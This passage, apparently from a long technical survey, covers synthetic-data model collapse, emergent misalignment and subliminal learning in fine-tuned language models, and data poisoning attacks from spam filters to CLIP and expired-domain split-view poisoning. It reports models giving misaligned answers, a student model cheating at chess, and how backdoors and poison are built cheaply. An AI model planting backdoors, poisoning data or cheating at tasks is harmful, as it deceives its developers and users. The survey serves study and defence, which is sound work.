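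Experiments with language models of 9 to 125 million parameters agreed with the theory. Replacing data raised the loss on test text from one generation to the next, while accumulating it kept the loss level or lowered it. The original data was a set of simple children's stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written, so even the "real" text was synthetic. For a model that generated pictures of faces, error rose slowly even when data accumulated, and details such as glasses disappeared from the pictures.

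Some of the dispute over model collapse is about how to define it. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 publications. The paper shares two authors with Gerstgrasser's. Two teams looked at the same graph, in which a face generator's error doubled over five generations and then levelled off. One team counted any rise in error as collapse, while the other counted only a rise without limit. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming forecasts assume developers delete their real data, which they consider unrealistic, but they still regard the loss of rare cases as a real threat.

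Synthetic data can still do harm when the error is bounded. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues found in *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) that in a regression problem, as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger training sets from improving the model. The small-ε formula suggests this happens because synthetic data from an imperfect model is biased in a consistent direction. The resulting shift depends on the fraction of bad data, so it remains as the dataset grows and the random error shrinks. This result is compatible with Gerstgrasser's paper, because error can stay bounded over many generations and still be higher than it would be with real data alone. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites earlier work in which accumulation led to that outcome.

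The largest test so far covers only one generation, but at a more realistic scale. Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, trained over 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on as many as 200 billion tokens. On large datasets, models trained on a mix of one-third model-rephrased web pages and two-thirds natural text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than those trained on natural text alone. Textbook-style passages that a model wrote from outlines did worse. Training on them alone gave a notably higher loss, and a mix with two-thirds textbooks also did worse than plain web text, although a mix with one-third did better after about 20 billion tokens. Rephrasing may have been safer because it retains the content of an existing page.

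### What decides whether an error washes out

Bad data does less harm when its errors are independent, because unrelated errors partly cancel. If 10,000 bad examples each pull a parameter up or down by one unit at random, the total pull is typically about 100 units, but if they share a cause and all pull the same way, it is 10,000. *Break Step* (2026) traced some rapid model collapse to a shared cause, a sampling program that repeated the same random draws in every generation. With the repeated draws, seven of the eight models tested quickly lost vocabulary variety. When each request had its own random seed, all seven kept it, although five of the eight models still drifted slowly. Some published experiments may therefore have overstated how fast collapse happens.

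The concentration of errors can matter more than their number, as with the patched cat photographs and the Portuguese mail. A small group is vulnerable even when its errors are random. If staff mislabelled each Portuguese message with probability 0.4, most labels would still be correct, but the filter would need about 25 times as many messages to learn as reliably as it would from clean labels, and the office has supplied only 200.

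Copies of a mistake are not independent errors. If 50 websites copy the same false sentence, a model that trains on all of them is pulled in the same direction 50 times. Training on the same data several times can have a similar effect. When a model trains on samples drawn exactly from its own output distribution, the gradient is zero on average, so a single pass doesn't push it in any consistent direction. Further passes over the same samples push it toward whatever happened to be over-represented in them. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026), the spread of a model's outputs stayed level over five rounds of single-pass self-training. More generally, self-training changed the models' overall confidence, which developers can correct afterwards, far more than it changed their knowledge.

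Finally, an error lasts longer if nothing in the training data contradicts it. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) retrained a programming model on its own output for five rounds, and the share of problems it solved on one benchmark fell from 45.1% to 4.9%. Keeping only code that compiled raised the final figure to just 10.4%, and a quality filter raised it to 9.8%. A program can compile and still give the wrong answer, so a compile check lets many errors through.

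*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) used a stronger check. A model with 4 billion parameters proposed its own tasks, but an interpreter (a program that runs code) supplied the answers, so the model's wrong guesses did not become labels. Over three generations the training set grew from 300 to 2,100 examples, and accuracy on a fresh exam rose from 8.3% before training to 16.7%. Retraining on the same 2,100 examples with a different random seed gave 16.9%.

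## Can a narrow flaw in the data change behaviour elsewhere?

Fine-tuning a language model can change its behaviour on subjects far from the training data, whereas a spam filter trained on mislabelled Portuguese mail goes wrong on Portuguese mail. Models trained on insecure code have given harmful answers to questions about money and history, and models trained only on numbers generated by another model have picked up that model's favourite animal.

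### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the answer did not mention it. When the team then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers recommended crimes or praised dictators. They named this effect emergent misalignment and reported it in 2025, and again in *Nature* in January 2026.

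A second language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment with human values and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence, a threshold meant to exclude gibberish. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) gives the original rates of misaligned answers as 20% on eight questions the team had selected and 6% on 48 questions it had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open coding model.

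Two control datasets helped narrow down the cause. One paired the same requests with secure code. The other kept the insecure code but had users request it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Models trained on either set gave almost no misaligned answers. Betley and colleagues suggested that the teaching request gives the insecure code an innocent explanation, while the original data implies a malicious author.

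Later work has weakened that contrast. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues retested GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching version. When questions were worded like the classroom requests, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, compared with almost none from models trained on secure code. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. In Nadaf's own runs on a 14-billion-parameter model, the teaching version did at least as much harm as the plain one, with 4.5–8.0% of answers misaligned, compared with 1.8–5.2%.

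Other kinds of bad data have the same effect. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) generated 6,000 wrong answers in each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. Every set made GPT-4o more misaligned than insecure code did, while correct answers to the same questions did not make it misaligned. Subtly wrong advice did slightly more harm than obviously wrong advice.

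Models vary widely in how vulnerable they are. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 the worst possible. The average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may reflect lost skill. The training method may not have reached most of Qwen3.8's unusual architecture, which could explain its low score. On the original eight questions, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a misalignment rate of 0.00 averaged over the eight models, although it did increase discriminatory answers. The 20% figure for GPT-4o is therefore a poor guide to other models.

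### Dose and repair

Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the share of bad ones. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but for code, it appeared only when 75% of the examples were insecure. Repair looked easy, since about 120 examples of secure code cut a misaligned GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%.

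The measured rate of misaligned answers depends on which questions the tester asks. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful chat, and its rate on the standard questions stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But a model trained on 20% insecure code had a rate of 22.3% when told to format its answers like the code in the training data. The chat examples had confined the bad behaviour to one context without removing it, which the team calls conditional misalignment. When the team instead trained a model on pure insecure code and then on 10,000 chat examples, the rate was 0.41% in the coding format, about ten times the rate without that format. A rate of 0.41% is still low, so the later training had removed most of the bad behaviour.

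Some reports of very fast repair may be mistaken. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) initially found that a model trained on risky financial advice recovered after only 40 good examples and then resisted further bad training. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the team matched their lengths, the rapid recovery largely disappeared, and bad data could misalign the repaired model again.

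### A preference passed on through numbers

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning, in which nothing is visibly wrong with the training examples, unlike in emergent misalignment. *Nature* published the work in April 2026.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment on open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They told one copy of a model, the teacher, to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue lists of random three-digit numbers. They discarded any reply containing anything except three-digit numbers and separators, and trained a second copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining replies. They then asked the student questions such as what its favourite animal was. When the teacher was told to love wolves, the share of a Qwen model's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%.

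The teacher and student normally have to start from the same base model. Cloud and colleagues found that a liking for owls passed between copies of one model but not, for example, from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Their theoretical argument explains why a shared starting point matters. Let θ₀ be the parameters that both models start from, and θ₀ + δ the teacher's parameters after a small change that gives it the trait. On any prompt, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jδ, where J is the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output. If the student takes one gradient step towards the teacher's output under squared loss, its parameters move by

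step size × JᵀJδ

To find how far this step goes in the teacher's direction, multiply it by δ. The result is

step size × |Jδ|²

which is a square and so cannot be negative. Whatever the prompt is about, the step never takes the student away from the teacher's change, and it usually takes the student some way towards it. If the student starts from different parameters, its J is different, and the gap between the two outputs also includes every other difference between the models, so the guarantee fails.

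The argument covers only one small training step and gives no minimum size for the effect. In practice, the effect is fragile. Nief and colleagues found it when they used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small add-on, but not when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The student that mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers did so in only 12.9% when the testers left out the system prompt used in its training. Llama 3.1 did not show the effect.

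Where the effect does occur, it can transfer more than animal preferences. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) found that animal preferences passed through training data for eight new tasks. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters and had it answer 11,000 unrelated requests. A student trained on those answers improved its letter-counting accuracy from 27.3% to 59.8%. In another experiment, a teacher that cheated at a computer chess task generated 100,000 number sequences. A student trained on them tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. All these students were trained with LoRA, so the results do not rule out the objection that the effect depends on it.

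A backdoor can pass between models in the same way. *Beyond Owls* trained a teacher model to reply in French when a prompt contained a certain kind of first name. A student model trained on numbers the teacher generated replied in French to 23.5% of such prompts and to none of the others, although its training data contained no names and no French.

An attacker would find this hard to use as poison. The attacker needs a teacher built on the victim's base model, which is possible for open models but much harder for closed ones. In the backdoor experiment, the student also learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which an attacker who only publishes text does not supply. A version that used plain text took 4.5 million number sequences, compared with 90,000 when the student had the probabilities. In all these experiments, the teacher's output made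 up the student's whole training set, so they do not show how much other data would cancel the effect. *Phantom transfer* (2026), cited in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), argues that data poisoning can survive defences that work on the data.

### Backdoors from harmless facts

In late 2025 Betley and colleagues showed that training examples can be harmless individually but harmful together. In one experiment, which Dubiński and colleagues repeated, the training data mixed about 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 short answers about personal matters. Each answer was harmless, but all 90 fitted the life of the same notorious dictator. They also shared a formatting instruction, which became the trigger. GPT-4.1 behaved normally without this instruction. When the instruction was present, the model gave the dictator's name as its own in 31% of replies and gave misaligned answers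 to 11% of the standard questions.

The model had combined the facts into a character and then produced views that were not in its training data. Betley and colleagues also describe "inductive backdoors", in which the data contains neither the trigger nor the behaviour and the model learns both by generalising, so searching the data for the trigger will not find it.

### Why a narrow lesson spreads

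The best-known explanation is that the model already contains something like a bad character, learned from fiction and web text in pretraining. Training on wrong advice strengthens this character because the character makes such advice more probable, and it affects answers on every subject.

Wang and colleagues looked for such a character in GPT-4o's activations, the numbers that the network computes while processing text. They found a direction in the activations that was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to a normal model's activations produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from a misaligned model's activations reduced such answers. In their tests, its activity increased more during fine-tuning in every misaligned model than in any aligned one. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of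 Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four open models and traced them to web documents about villains and domination.

Nadaf tested whether the structure exists before the bad training. He gave a model without this training identical text under instructions that described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded the directions in which its activations differed. Blocking those directions throughout fine-tuning on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking random directions had no effect. But because the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, the experiment shows only that the model used these directions to learn that behaviour, not that they caused it to spread.

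Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute that a single character is responsible. They measured how close each test question was to the training data in the original model's activations, and found that closer questions tended to get worse answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 across 12 settings. Different datasets also did not always produce similar directions. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had a similarity of 0.77 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the similarity between those for bad medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misalignment from 4.5% to 15.3%.

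Li and colleagues also argue that a model told to act evil shows no such pattern of distance. Their average across the four models they tested supports this, but the models differed widely. In one, the instruction produced as strong a correlation as fine-tuning did (−0.66 and −0.65).

Another explanation is that models tend to learn a broad rule even when a narrow one also fits the training data. A dataset of bad advice about money fits both "give bad advice" and "give bad advice about money and good advice about everything else", but the first rule is simpler. According to the summary of this argument in *Follow the Gradient* (2026), the broad rule also reaches a lower loss, is more stable and has more influence on the model's output.

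A toy calculation shows how influence alone could favour the broad rule. Suppose the shift towards bad financial advice is

3g + n

where g is a parameter that affects advice on every subject and n affects only finance. The factor of 3 is invented, and represents a strong general notion of bad advice left over from pretraining. Training requires a total shift of 1. Starting from zero, gradient descent moves g three times as far as n because g has three times the effect, and it stops at g = 0.3 and n = 0.1. Advice on every other subject then shifts by 0.9, although the data never mentioned it.

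The same sum may explain why dilution hides the problem. Good advice on other subjects forces g back to 0, so n must rise to 1, and the flaw remains at full strength wherever n applies. If the bad examples cover four subjects, each with its own n, the shift on all remaining subjects rises from 0.9 to 36/37, about 0.97. Nadaf found that a fixed amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when he spread it over four subjects. The persona account also predicts this, since bad advice on four subjects is better evidence of a bad character.

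Direct evidence for the simpler-rule account is limited. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried various learning-rate schedules to steer a model towards a narrower solution. None gave clearly better behaviour on other subjects at the same or lower training loss, but they tried this with only one model and one dataset.

Shared initial parameters explain subliminal learning well, but they are a poor explanation for emergent misalignment. Most of the bad advice in these experiments came from language models, so it could in principle have carried hidden signals. To rule this out, Zhang and colleagues used chemistry answers written by people on a public forum, and these caused misalignment too. Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with reinforcement learning, in which the model wrote its own answers and received only a score for each, so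 it had no teacher's text to copy.

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests that narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by wearing away earlier safety training. Wang and colleagues' results count against this as a full explanation, because a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training became about as misaligned as the ordinary one. The persona and simpler-rule accounts are compatible, since the general rule could consist of a persona. Domingues and colleagues call the cause contested and note that supporters of each account have tested it on different models and data.

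### Checking examples one at a time

A reviewer who reads each training example can catch insecure code or wrong medical advice, but may still underestimate the risk by assuming that a flaw in a coding dataset affects only the model's code. The answer alone may also not show how serious the flaw is, because the same flawed code had different effects depending on the request paired with it.

Other harmful datasets would pass such a review. In Zhang and colleagues' chemistry data, even the highest-voted answers caused some misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones. The facts about the dictator were individually harmless, so a reviewer would have to notice what they had in common. A reviewer would see nothing wrong in a list of numbers, because what matters is which model wrote it, and only a record of where the data came from would show that.

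Testing the finished model can catch some of what a review misses, provided the tests include prompts that resemble the training data. Dubiński and colleagues' diluted models would have passed if tested only on the standard questions. Measuring activity inside the model may give earlier warning. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic-persona direction became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. Testers also need to check for traits other than the one they suspect. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that a teacher's preference can appear in the student as a similar preference, sometimes more strongly than the original.

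## How do attackers poison training data?

An attacker who poisons training data first decides how the trained model should fail, then looks for examples that will make training produce that failure. Finding them is easy for a spam filter but hard for deep neural networks, and several methods that looked powerful when researchers first published them worked much less well under ordinary training conditions.

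### Lowering overall accuracy

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) describes an early test from 2004, in which Stern, Mason and Shepherd added common English words to spam. The filter's precision (the share of messages marked as spam that really were spam) fell from 84% to 67% in one trial and from 94% to 84% in another.

Nelson and colleagues later worked out the best attack of this kind on SpamBayes. Because the filter scores words separately, adding words to an attack message never hurts the attacker, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail does best by including every word it might contain. The team approximated this with word lists. A list of 90,000 words from online discussion groups did more damage than an English dictionary of 98,568 words because it included the slang and misspellings found in real mail. When attack messages using that list made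 up 1% of the training data, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate messages.

### The two-level problem

Most attacks are harder to plan, because the attacker has to predict how the poison will affect the trained model. Researchers write this as a two-level problem. Let P be the set of poisoned examples, and θ(P) the parameters from training on P together with the honest data.

Inner level: θ(P) = the parameters with the lowest training loss on the honest data plus P

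Outer level: choose P so that θ(P) has the highest loss on fresh honest data

In a targeted attack, the goal at the outer level is instead to find the P that makes the model give the attacker's answer on the target. In both cases P is limited, for example by a maximum number of examples or a maximum change to each one.

For the straight-line fit used earlier, with its three honest points and one extra point (x, y), a formula solves the inner level:

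slope = (14 + xy) / (14 + x²)

At the outer level, the attacker then searches the points that the range check allows for one that gives the lowest slope. The result is (3, −3), the damaging point from the earlier example, or (−3, 3), which gives the same slope.

Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012), in *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, attacked a more useful kind of model. A support vector machine separates two classes with the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them, while allowing a few examples on the wrong side. Only examples on the edge of the gap, inside it, or on the wrong side of the boundary affect where the boundary lies. As long as the same examples determine the boundary, it shifts smoothly when the attacker's example moves slightly, so the attacker can calculate which movement raises the error most. The team started with a mislabelled example, moved it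 slightly in that direction, updated the model and repeated the process.

Biggio and colleagues tested a poisoning attack that adjusts a mislabelled training image to cause more errors. They used pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images. One poisoned image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%, well above the rate with the same image before adjustment. These figures come from example runs, and results varied widely when the team repeated the experiment on other random samples. The attack also assumed that the attacker knew all the training data, which the team called generally unrealistic, and chose the poisoned image's label, which they called an important practical limitation.

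An attacker can't feasibly do the same calculation for a deep network. To find out how changing one pixel affects the finished network, the attacker would have to trace the effect through every gradient step of training. The starting parameters and the order of the examples are also random, and an outsider can't see either. MetaPoison, a 2020 attack, traced the effect through only a few steps at a time. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Witches' Brew* that it still took as much computation as 8,893 passes through CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs used as the training data.

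### How a correctly labelled image changes the answer on another

An attacker who controls labels can easily make a network misclassify a particular image by adding that image to the training set with the wrong label. Clean-label attacks must achieve the same result with correctly labelled images.

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) poisoned training data with correctly labeled images. Their attack exploits the difference between how an image looks and how a network represents it. A classifier's last layer works on features, which are numbers that the earlier layers compute from the pixels. The team slightly altered a picture of a dog so that it still looked like a dog but had almost the same features as a chosen picture of a fish. A human checker correctly labels the altered picture "dog", and it enters the training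 set.

Suppose the last layer gives an image with features f the score w·f + c, where a positive score means "dog" and a negative one "fish". Write p for the poisoned dog picture and t for the target fish. Then

score(t) = score(p) + w·(f(t) − f(p)) ≥ score(p) − |w| × d

where d is the distance between the two sets of features. Because the label of p is "dog", training pushes its score above zero. If d is small enough, the fish's score has to rise above zero too, although the fish was never in the training data.

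The attack suits a common shortcut in which a developer takes a network somebody else trained, freezes the early layers and retrains only the last. Shafahi and colleagues retrained the last layer of such a network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish plus one poisoned picture. They repeated this with each of 1,099 test images as the target, and the network misclassified the target every time. Overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average, from 99.5%. The attack never failed partly because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights for 1,801 examples and could fit them all exactly.

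When training could change all the layers, the attack failed with a single poisoned image. Training altered the early layers until the poisoned image's features moved away from the target's and back among those of its own class. To prevent this, the team used about 50 poisoned images made from different originals and blended a faint copy of the target into each. This worked about 60% of the time on a task where the target was a bird and the poisoned images were dogs, but the blending made the images harder to pass off as untouched.

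The attacker also needs a good guess at the victim network's features, which differ from network to network. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) addressed this with the convex polytope attack, which places several poisoned images around the target in feature space. *Deep k-NN Defense against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (2019) gives the example of a target aeroplane surrounded by poisoned frog images. The decision boundary shifts to include the poisoned frogs, so the aeroplane is classified as a frog too.

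Geiping and colleagues dropped the idea of matching features and matched gradients instead. A copy of the target with the wrong label would pull the parameters towards the attacker's answer. Their method alters correctly labelled images until their combined pull points in roughly the same direction. Let g be the average gradient of the poisoned images and h the gradient that the mislabelled target would have had. A small training step on the poisoned images then changes the loss on the attacker's answer by about

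−step size × (g·h)

This is negative whenever the angle between g and h is less than 90 degrees, so ordinary training on the poison makes the attacker's answer more likely. The attacker computes the match on one trained network and relies on it roughly holding for the victim's network. In the team's measurements, the average alignment stayed positive throughout training on poisoned data but turned negative on clean data.

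Avoiding the two-level calculation made the attack fast enough to use on ImageNet, which has more than a million training images. It took less than four hours on one graphics processor, compared with more than 500 days for MetaPoison. With 0.05% of the images poisoned, and no pixel changed by more than 8 levels out of 255, a network trained from scratch gave the target the attacker's label 80% of the time. The attack worked less well on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose workings the team could not see, even with a higher poison rate and larger pixel changes. The attacker's label came first in only one of five runs, though it was among the top five answers in all of them.

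### Backdoors and clean test scores

A targeted attack of this kind works on one image chosen in advance, whereas a backdoor works on any input that contains the trigger.

In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) studied the risk to companies that pay someone else to train a network or download one ready-made. Their attacker controls the whole training process and can change the data, the settings or the finished parameters. In one experiment, they trained a classifier of US traffic signs to read stop signs bearing a particular sticker as speed limit signs. Accuracy on ordinary signs fell by less than 1%. The backdoor partly survived when they retrained the network to recognise Swedish signs, and the trigger still cut accuracy by 25% on average.

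Gu and colleagues explain the high scores on clean data by imagining two networks side by side, one that classifies signs and one that only detects the trigger. The second overrides the first only when it detects the trigger. A single large network can do both jobs, and an ordinary accuracy check tests only how well it classifies signs.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, showed that an attacker needs far less control. Their attacker could only add a few labelled examples, and knew neither the network's design nor the rest of the training data. They tested the attack on a face recognition system with about 600,000 training images. Around 50 poisoned images created a backdoor that made the system identify more than 90% of inputs containing the trigger as the person the attacker had chosen. Five were enough for a narrower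 backdoor that responded only to inputs resembling one particular image. The team also made wearable triggers that worked on people in front of a camera. The attacker had to supply the labels, which is why Chen and colleagues had in mind an insider on the team that collects the data.

### Image-text models

Anyone who posts a picture online can write its caption, so training a model on captioned web pictures gives outsiders the same control over labels that Chen and colleagues' insider had. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is trained this way. It has one network for images and one for text, and each turns its input into a list of numbers called an embedding. Training moves the embeddings of an image and its caption closer together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, a method called contrastive learning. To classify a picture, the user compares its embedding with those of descriptions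 such as "a photo of a cat" and picks the closest.

Carlini and Terzis (2021), in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, trained CLIP-style models on 3 million captioned web images. For a targeted attack, they paired the target image with captions describing a different class, chosen by the attacker. With three such pairs, or 0.0001% of the training data, 40% of the models put the target in the attacker's class, out of 1,000 classes. On a set of 15 million images, 15 poisoned pairs succeeded 20% of the time. For a backdoor, they added a small patch to 300 varied images, or 0.01% of the training data, and gave them captions for the attacker's class. The models then put half of the test images with the patch in that class. None of the poisoned models was significantly less accurate on clean images.

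Contrastive training makes poisoning harder in one way. The model can fit a false caption by moving the text's embedding instead of the image's, which can leave the image's classification unchanged. Carlini and Terzis therefore used many different captions, because moving one image's embedding is simpler than moving the embeddings of dozens of sentences.

They also varied the amount of honest data, and measured the backdoor's strength by how similar a model rated two unrelated images once both had the patch. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was about equally strong whether the dataset had 50,000 images or 3 million, although the poison rate fell from 0.6% to 0.01%. With 75, it kept its strength until the dataset reached about a million images, then weakened. The number of poisoned images therefore mattered more than their share of the dataset, but only above some minimum number. Later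 research has looked for the same pattern in language models. In the original experiments, larger models were also easier to attack. A model with one million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million, which is still small by present standards, learned it every time.

*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) still cites the 0.01% result and contrasts it with the 1–10% poison rate that backdoors generally need when people label the training data. This overstates the difference, because Chen and colleagues' attack on a system trained on labelled faces used only 50 poisoned faces in 600,000, or about 0.008%.

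### What the attacker knows and controls

Much of the variation in how many poisoned examples these attacks need comes from the threat model. Control of labels makes the largest difference. Carlini and Terzis could train the model on the target itself with a false caption, and needed three examples. Geiping and colleagues had to leave the labels alone and keep their changes almost invisible, and needed hundreds. The number also depends on how much of the network the victim retrains. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, retraining more of it raised the number from one poisoned image to about 50.

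An attack's success can also depend on how the victim trains the model. Developers commonly shift, crop and mirror training images at random so that a network learns to ignore such changes. In tests on CIFAR-10 with a poison rate of 1%, Geiping and colleagues' attack succeeded every time without these random changes and 32.5% of the time with them. When the team accounted for the changes while making the poison, the attack's success rate rose back to 91%. A defence that works because the attacker did not expect it may therefore fail once the attacker plans for it.

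An attacker may also benefit from seeing the rest of the training data. Deng, Garg and colleagues (2020) proved in *A Separation Result Between Data-oblivious and Data-aware Poisoning Attacks* that this can help even an attacker who already knows the statistical distribution the data comes from. Their proof concerns LASSO, a form of regression that sets most of its coefficients to zero and so picks out the few inputs that seem to matter. A drug company might want an irrelevant measurement to appear among the causes of a disease. For some kinds of data, an attacker who sees the actual records can achieve this with far less poisoned data than one who knows only the distribution. In some of the team's experiments, even seeing 20% of the records gave little advantage over seeing none. Keeping a training set secret may therefore give some protection, though the proof does not cover deep networks.

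### Do the attacks survive standard conditions?

By 2020 many attacks had reported high success rates, but each team had chosen its own network, training method and test images. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) re-created four of the original tests, then changed one condition at a time. Shafahi and colleagues' feature collision attack succeeded 92% of the time in its original setting. The rate fell to 51% when the victim used a more common training algorithm and randomly altered the training images, and to 7% when the testers mirrored the target image. This sensitivity to mirroring is a serious weakness in an attack meant to hide a real object that cameras see from many angles. Some of the supposedly clean images were also visibly damaged, including one of a cat that had become unrecognisable.

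The team then built a common benchmark. Each test averages 100 trials with randomly chosen targets, and the attacker may change each pixel by at most 8 levels out of 255. A trial succeeds if the victim network puts the target in the attacker's class. The table gives the results on CIFAR-10. Besides the attacks already described, it includes bullseye polytope (a later refinement of convex polytope) and two backdoor attacks that use correctly labelled images.

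| Attack | Original conditions | Last layer retrained, network known | Last layer retrained, network unknown | Trained from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 92% | 22% | 7% | 1.3% |
| Convex polytope | 88% | 33% | 7% | 0.7% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 86% | 5% | 6.5% | 1.0% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 69% | 10% | 9.5% | 2.7% |
| Bullseye polytope | not re-created | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% |
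| Gradient matching | not re-created | not tested | not tested | 26% |

The four older attacks did badly in every setting. Bullseye polytope was strong only against a network the attacker already had, but this is a realistic case because many developers build on the same public models. Schwarzschild and colleagues also varied the size of the dataset while keeping the poison rate at 1%, and success rates did not consistently rise or fall. Attacks tested on datasets of different sizes are therefore not comparable, even at the same poison rate.

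Gradient matching was the main answer to this criticism. In Geiping and colleagues' own runs of the from-scratch benchmark, the attack succeeded in 45% of trials when the victim's network had the same design as the attacker's, but in only 8% against one quite different design. Making the poison with six networks of three designs raised the success rate against that design to 35% and the average over all three designs to 41%. The criticism was right about the early clean-label attacks, but it did not show that poisoning a network trained from scratch was impractical.

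The benchmark also leaves out cases that are easier for the attacker. Its limit on pixel changes makes sense when the attacker has to get past a human labeller. But Chen and colleagues' insider could choose the labels, and nobody reads most of the captions in a web-scale dataset.

Recent research applies the same ideas to models that answer questions about pictures. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys poisoning attacks from 2024 and 2025, including one that makes a model describe a concept other than the one in the picture. Others plant backdoors that make the model produce harmful text when an image contains the trigger. Schwarzschild and colleagues' warning applies to these attacks too, because success rates measured on different models and datasets do not show which attack is the most dangerous.

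## How does bad data get into training sets, and has it been done on purpose?

Most researchers who study poisoning assume that the attacker's examples have reached the training set. Accidentally bad data gets there without help because a crawler (a program that collects web pages automatically) copies whatever a page contains, but an attacker needs a way to get examples in. Researchers have found several ways that look cheap enough to be practical. People have also tried to corrupt commercial AI products, and sometimes changed the output that users saw. But there is no public proof that an outsider has poisoned the training data of a major language model.

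### Pages that change after a dataset is published

Many publishers of captioned image collections release a list of web addresses with a caption for each, because storage costs, privacy and copyright discourage them from distributing the images themselves. Anyone who wants to train on the collection downloads the images later, sometimes after several years. LAION-400M, released in 2021, is a list of 408 million such pairs.

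An address is not guaranteed to still return the picture the publisher saw. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described an attack that exploits this. They called it split-view poisoning, because the publisher and the person downloading see different content. The simplest version uses expired domain names. Website owners rent their domain names, and if an owner stops renewing one, anyone can register it and put new pictures at the old addresses. The captions stay fixed in the published list, so the attacker controls the images but not the text.

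The team looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022. It counted a domain as buyable if it had expired and was for sale. In LAION-400M, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. An attacker who bought the domains with the lowest cost per image could have controlled 0.01% of the dataset, about 41,000 images, for $60 a year at 2023 prices. For $1,000, the attacker could have controlled at least 0.05%.

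Older lists were more exposed. In a collection of celebrity faces from 2010, 6.48% of the images were on expired domains. But even on the day COYO-700M was released, which happened during the study, an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1% of its images for less than $1,000. Collecting the list had taken nearly a year, long enough for some of the first domains to expire.

A new owner can affect only people who download the pictures after the purchase, so the attack works only if people keep using old lists. To measure how often they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six domains from each dataset, returned an error to every request, and logged where each request came from. They counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned. This is probably an undercount, because they included a download only if a single internet address had requested at least 90% of the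 dataset's images on their domains.

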